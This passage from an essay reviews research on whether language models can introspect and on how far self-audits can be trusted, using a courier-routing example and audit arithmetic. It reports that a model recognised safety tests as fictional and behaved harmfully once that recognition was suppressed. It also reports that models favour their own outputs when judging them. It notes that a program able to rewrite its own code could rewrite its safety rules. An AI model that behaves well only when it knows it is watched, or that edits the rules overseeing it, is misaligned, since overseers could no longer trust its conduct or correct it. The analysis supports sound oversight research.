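3. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. Add the bread pattern to the model's activations while it handles that question.

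Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injected thought before naming it, because otherwise it could have inferred the thought from its own words. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time on 50 concepts. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

That is evidence that the model has some real access to its own state, but a record that misses four events out of five is a poor basis for an audit. The model also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment, which matters because an auditor usually doesn't know in advance what to ask about. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

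Lindsey also tested reports made afterwards by putting an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's own reply and then asking whether the word was intentional. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model called the word intentional. So the model uses its earlier internal states when it explains itself, and doesn't only reread the text. The second answer was still wrong, because Lindsey had chosen the word in both cases.

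Lederman and Mahowald repeated the main experiment on two large open models, Qwen and Llama, with 821 concepts. Depending on where in the network they injected the concept, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections but correctly named at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whatever the injected concept was. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models could detect an injection but then made up what the concept was, as Nisbett and Wilson said of people. Even their reports of an injection weren't always reliable, since at one setting Qwen also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials.

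Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that noticing an injection is introspection. In Lindsey's design, the injection is the only unusual event, so a model that merely detects something odd would pass. They added trials in which a strange prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often labelled these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues compare this with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. Such a rule could be right very often without representing anything about the system's reasoning.

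Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. A simple classifier given only the input did about as well as the models or better. When Singh and colleagues instead used arbitrary labels that couldn't be inferred from the content of the question, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label. A model that seems to report its own internal state may therefore just be inferring the label from the question.

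Some evidence is more favourable. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features in a classification task. The models could then state those weights accurately, even though the questions contained no clues to them. But they may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing the decision as they made it.

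The low rates of noticing may also partly reflect how readily models report noticing anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to notice injected patterns in one model, Gemma, to two groups of internal features. One group produces the answer "no" by default, and the other suppresses the first when a pattern is injected. Removing the model's tendency to refuse requests raised the share of injections it noticed from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

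### What a model can put into words

A model may also use information it can't report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduce a tool that lists, at each point in a model's processing, the words the model is disposed to say then or later. They call the patterns behind these words the J-space. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared on the list before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, the model reported that it had thought of rugby.

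They then divided the model's internal representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. Swapping this part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder, scaled to the same strength.

The remainder still affects what the model does. In one test, the model had to continue a passage whose next word belonged in the past tense. It chose the right tense, but "past" never appeared in its J-space. When the researchers gave it the same passage and asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. The model used the tense in both cases, but made it available for report only when the question required it. If the courier model relied on a pattern in the traffic data without making it available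 for report, its explanation might never mention the pattern.

The 93% is a share of variance, so it doesn't mean that 93% of a model's reasons are hidden. The tool is also approximate and mostly limited to concepts that a single word or part of a word can express. The model still wrote fluently with the J-space suppressed, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. That suggests the model's reports may be more informative about step-by-step deliberation than about habits.

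### Is there an introspection threshold?

Zhang and colleagues, who used Kleene's theorem to construct programs that rewrite their own code, think that a lack of self-knowledge limits self-improvement. They take the idea from John von Neumann, who observed that machines usually build things simpler than themselves, while living things have offspring as complex as they are. He argued that a sufficiently complex machine could also build something as complex as itself. In his design, a constructor builds machines from blueprints, a copier duplicates the blueprints and a controller directs both. Given a blueprint of all three parts, the machine can build a complete copy of itself and give that copy a duplicate of the blueprint.

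Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improvement has a similar threshold, and that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can recover a complete description of itself, simulate itself for a limited number of steps, judge the result and rewrite itself accordingly. They find no evidence that current language models can do all four.

One of their theorems is that a program with these abilities can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps. In the proof, the program goes through all possible texts in order, and its evaluator accepts every one. This shows that the program can change any part of itself, but it has little to do with improvement, because the same procedure would produce the worst possible route chooser as surely as the best.

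Another theorem is supposed to show that introspection is necessary. Its proof starts with a system that can write anything into any part of its code and leave the rest unchanged. An edit that changes nothing must result in the system's complete code, so, according to the proof, the system must be able to produce all of that code from an internal description.

The argument works for a system that has to write out its successor in full. But a program can overwrite one line of its code in memory without being able to reproduce the rest. The theorem also assumes that nothing outside the system supplies its code, whereas a hyperagent can read its own files. And few improvements require the ability to make any change anywhere in the code. For example, the courier program could become more accurate for years by changing only its numbers.

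A system would need more than complete access to itself to give an accurate account of its reasons. The engineers who train a language model have all its weights and can run it as often as they like, but they still need experiments like Lindsey's to learn what influenced an answer.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their formal results don't guarantee improvement in practice. They also point out that current models are poor at improving themselves by their own judgment, citing, for example, Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that models often get worse when they revise their reasoning without outside feedback. Unreliable judgment explains that result at least as well as an incomplete self-description does.

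If a program can rewrite all its code, it can rewrite any safety rule in that code and the code that enforces it. Zhang and colleagues infer that only something the program can't edit, such as separate hardware or human oversight, can guarantee that the rule survives.

### Why more audits help less and less

If an audit misses errors, running it again or having another copy of the same model check the result may catch them, but this helps less when the audits miss the same errors.

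Suppose 10% of the courier model's decisions are wrong. A fifth of these errors, or 2% of all decisions, are invisible to every audit the model can carry out. Each audit catches and corrects 70% of the others. After n audits, the percentage of wrong decisions is

2 + 8 × 0.3ⁿ.

| Number of audits | Wrong decisions with a shared blind spot (%) | Wrong decisions if audits miss errors independently (%) |
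|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

With the blind spot, the error rate never falls below 2%, however many audits follow, whereas it approaches zero without one. The last column is based on each audit having a 56% chance of catching any given error. A first audit catches the same share when there is a blind spot (70% of four fifths), so the two cases have the same error rate after one audit.

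Later audits don't make the blind spot obvious either. They correct 5.6%, then 1.7%, then 0.5% of all decisions, and soon find almost nothing. The model's audits would give the same result if there were nothing left to fix.

The example also assumes, optimistically, that audits do no harm. Suppose each audit also turns 1% of the correct decisions into errors, and a fifth of these new errors are invisible too. The error rate then falls to 5.3%, 4.1% and 3.8% after one, two and three audits, but the fourth raises it to 3.9%. Further audits keep raising it because invisible errors accumulate.

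### Do copies share blind spots?

The Gemma experiments provide evidence of persistent blind spots within one model. The model detected 258 of the 500 injected concepts less than 32% of the time. In one experiment, it detected concepts from this group in 8.8% of trials and concepts from the other group in 66.1%.

If those rates applied to all 500 concepts, the model would notice about 37% of injections overall. Three attempts per concept would miss 41% of the concepts, nearly all from the harder group, compared with 26% if every concept were equally easy to notice. The real difference between the groups may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers sorted the concepts by how often the model noticed them.

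Wrong answers can also repeat. If Qwen made two wrong guesses independently, both would be "apple" 56% of the time. Agreement between two copies of a model is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two witnesses who are unlikely to make the same mistake. A model from another company may not be fully independent either, because Llama also favoured "apple".

Models may also rate their own work too favourably. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that language models can recognise their own outputs to some extent, and that this ability is associated with a preference for those outputs.

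None of these experiments measured how often copies of a model miss the same errors when they audit its decisions. The one-fifth share used in the calculation is therefore an assumption, and the true share probably varies by task.

### What an outside test adds

An outside test can help even if it catches fewer errors than a self-audit, as long as it misses different ones. Suppose customer complaints reveal half of the courier model's wrong decisions, including half of those the model can't detect. A self-audit catches more, 56%, when the decisions haven't been audited before. But after one self-audit has reduced the error rate to 4.4%, a second would reduce it to 2.7%, while complaints would reduce it to 2.2%, the same rate as after three self-audits.

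In the bridge case, both auditors relied on the mean error, and a third that used it would have made the same mistake. A customer who waited an extra 20 minutes at midday could have complained regardless of the mean.

The company can also test the model's explanations from outside. If the model's stated reason for choosing the ring road is that the main road was busy, the company can change the traffic data to show a quiet main road, keep everything else the same and run the model again. If the model still chooses the ring road, the stated reason wasn't necessary for the choice. It might still have been the actual reason, because another cause could have produced the same choice in its absence, as in Frankfurt's examples. Several tests, each changing a different input, would give a better idea of what the choice depended on.

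Tools that read activations offer a further check because they don't rely on what the model writes. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model's J-space, a sign that it had recognised the situation as a test. When they suppressed the activation patterns for these words, the model sometimes behaved harmfully where it otherwise hadn't. Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test, which an auditor who read only its answers could easily have missed.

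Outside tests also miss some faults. Customers complain about late parcels but rarely about vans that speed to arrive on time, so the company would need accident records or speed measurements to detect the speeding.
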